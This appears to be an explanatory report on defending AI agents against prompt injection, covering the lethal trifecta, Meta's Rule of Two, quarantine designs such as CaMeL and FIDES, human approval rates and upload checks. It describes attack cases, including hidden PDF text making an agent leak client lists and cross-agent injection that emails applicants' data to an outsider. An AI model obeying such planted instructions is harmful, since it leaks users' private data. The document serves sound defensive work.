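In PromptArmor's test of office tasks, attackers succeeded 2.4% of the time even against the most resistant model. A company whose assistant reads outside files should expect some hidden instructions to work. Training and classifiers make a model less likely to follow such an instruction. The system can also be designed to restrict what the model can do after reading the file, which can limit the damage if it follows the instruction.

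The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends using ordinary software to limit the system's actions, and reconsidering the use of a language model if the remaining risk is too high. This is the main advice of *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, one of the Centre's technical directors. The article argues that developers may never fully prevent injection, because a model has no built-in division between instructions and data. It compares a model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them by someone who lacks them.

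The article also passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A hotel chain can't open the company's salary files or send email from an employee's account, so an assistant that has just read the chain's price list shouldn't be able to either. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI also expects that nobody will ever fully solve the problem, even though it has good reason to reassure its customers.

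### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot used all three. Removing any one of them prevents the theft.

Willison considers the route by which data can leave a system the easiest part to remove, but developers can overlook such a route. His *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* collects several cases. In September 2025, a researcher showed that white text in a PDF could make the AI agent in Notion, an office application, leak a list of clients. The agent's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so a search could carry data to the attacker's server.

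Claude had a stricter rule for opening web pages. It could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. Another researcher used those links to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic then stopped Claude from following them.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI warns that an instruction in an uploaded file can still affect the answer. For the travel-policy assistant, the mode would make it much harder to steal a salary review, but it would not prevent a biased hotel recommendation.

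Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers harmful actions that don't send data anywhere, such as deleting files. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

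An agent that needs all three should have a person or another reliable check approve its actions. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and has a customer's private details. A person confirms every reservation and payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses that come from trusted sources.

The rule is easy to apply but coarse. If an employee uploads a price list and asks the assistant to email her manager a summary, she has to approve the email even if nothing is wrong with it. The designs below use more information to decide which actions are safe.

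### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees the untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to find the cheapest London hotel in the price list and email its name to her manager:

1. The planner reads the request and writes a plan.
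2. Ordinary software opens the price list and stores its text under a name, such as "prices". The planner sees only the name.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and picks a hotel, which the software stores as "hotel".
4. The software emails the content of "hotel" to the manager.

If the price list contains a command to send salary files to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The planner finished the plan before the software opened the file, so the command can't add a step.

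The command can still change what the quarantined model returns, for example by making it name an expensive hotel. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that makes the model return an empty summary. If the plan also takes the recipient's address from the file, the attacker can choose who receives the outgoing email.

### CaMeL

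Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL in 2025 to control the data as well as the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For the hotel request, a simplified program would be:

```
prices = read_file("price list")
hotel = ask_quarantined_model("Which London hotel is cheapest?", prices)
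send_email(manager, hotel)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It attaches two labels to every value, one for the sources it came from and one for the people who may read it. When it computes a value z from two others, x and y, the cautious way to combine their labels is

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

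For example, suppose only five managers may read the salary review, but everyone may read the travel policy. A text based on both has both files as sources, and only the five managers may read it.

Before each use of a tool, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the action and the labels on its inputs, then allows or denies it. A company could allow an email only if

sources(recipient) ⊆ {user, company directory} and recipient ∈ readers(text)

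The first condition blocks an email to an address from the price list. The second blocks an email that would send salary data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The wording of the file can't override these conditions, because the interpreter checks labels instead of interpreting the text.

A plan can include alternatives, such as booking a room if it costs at most $300 and otherwise asking the manager. The file can't add a third alternative, but it can influence which one the program takes. If the price list contained a false price of $290, the program would book the room without asking the manager and still be following the plan.

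In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks with planted attacks. They divided the tools among several agents, such as one for email and one for calendars, and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

Two older models account for most of that drop. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have succeeded. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, so the improvement came from quarantine and fixed plans alone.

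All the remaining successful attacks crossed from one agent to another. In a separate demonstration, one agent read job applications from a database, and a second included a summary of them in its request to a third, which sent messages. An instruction planted in the database remained in the summary. Each agent followed its own fixed plan, but the third treated the whole request as trusted, so its plan included an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

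The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately. Their interpreter rejects an instruction to another agent if the instruction depends on a tool's output. It passes that output as a named value that the other agent's planner can't read. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded. A company that adds a separate booking agent to its assistant would need the same protection.

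### What the protection costs

A CaMeL planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to describe every tool's output format in advance. Even so, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points on another benchmark of professional tasks. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this kind, including CaMeL, have cut task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%.

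A policy can also stop a plan halfway, after the system has already spent money or changed something. CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule such as

Always(book(room) ⇒ approved(room))

If the check finds a path on which the assistant books a room without approval, it sends the planner a description of the path, and the planner can add the missing approval step. The map simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe plans.

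Some other designs leave some of this enforcement to a second model instead of fixed software. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes DRIFT, which uses the second model to check whether each action follows the original plan, and Progent, which uses it to write and update the policies. An attacker who can mislead that model may get past the defence. ROPE is closer to CaMeL and blocks an action if a sensitive input, such as a payment recipient, comes from untrusted content.

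### Labels that change as the model reads

Some tasks can't be fully planned in advance. An assistant asked to handle the requests in an email, for example, has to read the email to learn what to do. Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the planner choose one step at a time and labels everything as trusted or untrusted. It hides untrusted text from the planner by default. The planner can view the text, but everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and FIDES then applies its security policies to block actions such as payments.

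The planner can also ask a quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most

log₂ n bits

If the company has eight approved hotels in London, the choice among them carries three bits of information. The price list could still lead the assistant to the wrong hotel, but three bits are far too few to carry an instruction. A company could therefore write a policy that lets the assistant act on such an answer.

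The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack, and then the total number of successful attacks in a separate test. The researchers excluded attacks that the benchmark had wrongly counted as successes.

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
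| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policies stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent, but they made that agent much less useful. FIDES recovered part of this loss, except on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often handled the hidden values badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

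The zeros depend on good labels and policies. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company can't know which fields future attacks will use. If its staff label the whole shared folder as trusted, a price list in the folder that contains an injected instruction will pass every check. Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and revise it when the tool changes.

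Many of the banking tasks failed by design, because they required the system to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are there to prevent. An expense form would cause the same problem for the travel-policy assistant. The assistant has to follow the form's directions to fill it in, but a system that treats the form as untrusted will block it from submitting the result.

Prudentia, a later Microsoft design that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, lets the user endorse a document once, so a harmless email containing ten tasks would need one endorsement instead of ten approvals. Prudentia also gives the planner the policies so that it can choose steps that comply. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every action with consequences.

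The designs look better in those figures than in a comparison with an unrestricted agent. Kolluri and colleagues argue that their comparison is fairer because many real products already ask for approval before important actions. Endorsement can fail with uploaded files, though, because an employee who looks at a PDF and endorses it also endorses any white text she couldn't see. The system should therefore show her the extracted text first.

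### The travel-policy assistant

If the assistant can only answer questions, an injected instruction can do harm mainly by distorting the answer or by leaking private data through a link or image in the answer, as in EchoLeak. Software can prevent most leaks by not loading outside images and by removing links that weren't in the user's files or search results. If the assistant has no access to private data, there is little to leak. These measures don't prevent distorted answers, and the employee can best protect herself against those by checking prices in the original file.

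The designs differ more once the assistant can also send emails and book rooms. This table compares how they handle a price list with hidden text. The last column assumes policies that require recipients and hotels to come from the user or the company's own records.

| Aim of the hidden text | Approval of every action | Quarantine and a fixed plan | Quarantine, a fixed plan and labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
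| Praise the chain in an answer | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Send an email nobody requested | Depends on the user | Blocked | Blocked |
| Redirect an email the user requested | Depends on the user | Not blocked if the address comes from the file | Blocked |
| Win a booking with a false price | Depends on the user | Not blocked | Blocked if the hotel's name comes from the file |

The final policy would also block a legitimate booking from the price list. The company could let the employee approve the hotel, or let the quarantined model choose only from approved hotels. The second option limits the damage to an overpriced room at a hotel the company already accepts. No design prevents the biased recommendation in the first row, because the user asked for a summary of the chain's own text.

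### What users approve

Several of these designs rely on a person to approve the remaining actions, which people do poorly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had a research company pay 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

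The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most permission requests with the automatic check. But the setting alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large. If users of the travel-policy assistant were equally inattentive, 86% of hostile emails would get past them.

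Auto mode is better than inattentive approval but gives no guarantee like CaMeL's. Willison accepts that people tire of permission requests, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. In a separate test of 72 injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without it, attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI's equivalent made a clearer difference, reducing the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individuals and teams.

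Users may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect disagreement about the work rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read the plans. An assistant with a fixed plan could show it to the employee once, and ask again only when a label blocks an action. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from, so when the assistant asks for approval to book a $290 room, it could say that the price comes from an outside file.

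### Checks at upload

Before any model reads a document, a company can also compare the extracted text with an image of each page, in a check similar to the one Lin describes. This can catch hostile text hidden in white letters, tiny print or altered text layers, but not a command written in ordinary, visible text.

The comparison has to tolerate recognition errors. If software misreads one character in 1,000 when it reads the image, the share of 100-character sentences with at least one error is

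1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A check that flagged every difference would therefore flag almost a tenth of the sentences in a file that nobody has tampered with. Flagging only whole sentences that are missing from the page image would avoid most of these false alarms, but it would miss a limit that reads $300 on the page and $800 in the text layer. The system could compare numbers separately and more strictly. Image descriptions for blind readers would also cause false alarms, since they are meant to be invisible.

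Removing hidden elements roughly halved the success of injected instructions in Guo and Wei's tests. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, tested a different combination of checks. Their system screens the user's question, marks retrieved text as less trusted than the developer's instructions, and inspects the answer before the user sees it. With GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, it lowered the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%, while the best single check lowered it to 38.6%. The system also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless samples. It doesn't screen files at upload, so these results don't show how well that would work.

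The company can also hold back files from outside until someone has reviewed them. Meta describes a similar arrangement for an internal coding agent, which filters data by author and lets people release files that the filter wrongly blocked. Holding files back suits a shared index, where a hostile file could reach every employee, but it works much less well when someone uploads a file and wants to ask about it immediately. The system could label that file as untrusted and load it only into that user's conversation, not the shared index.

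Files from colleagues also need checking, because Måløy showed that Copilot can copy hidden text into them. Origin labels could catch this if they stayed with the text, because the label on an employee's report would still list the outside file as a source. If the employee saves the report as an ordinary Word file and uploads it again, the label is lost unless the file format or the company's storage system preserves it.
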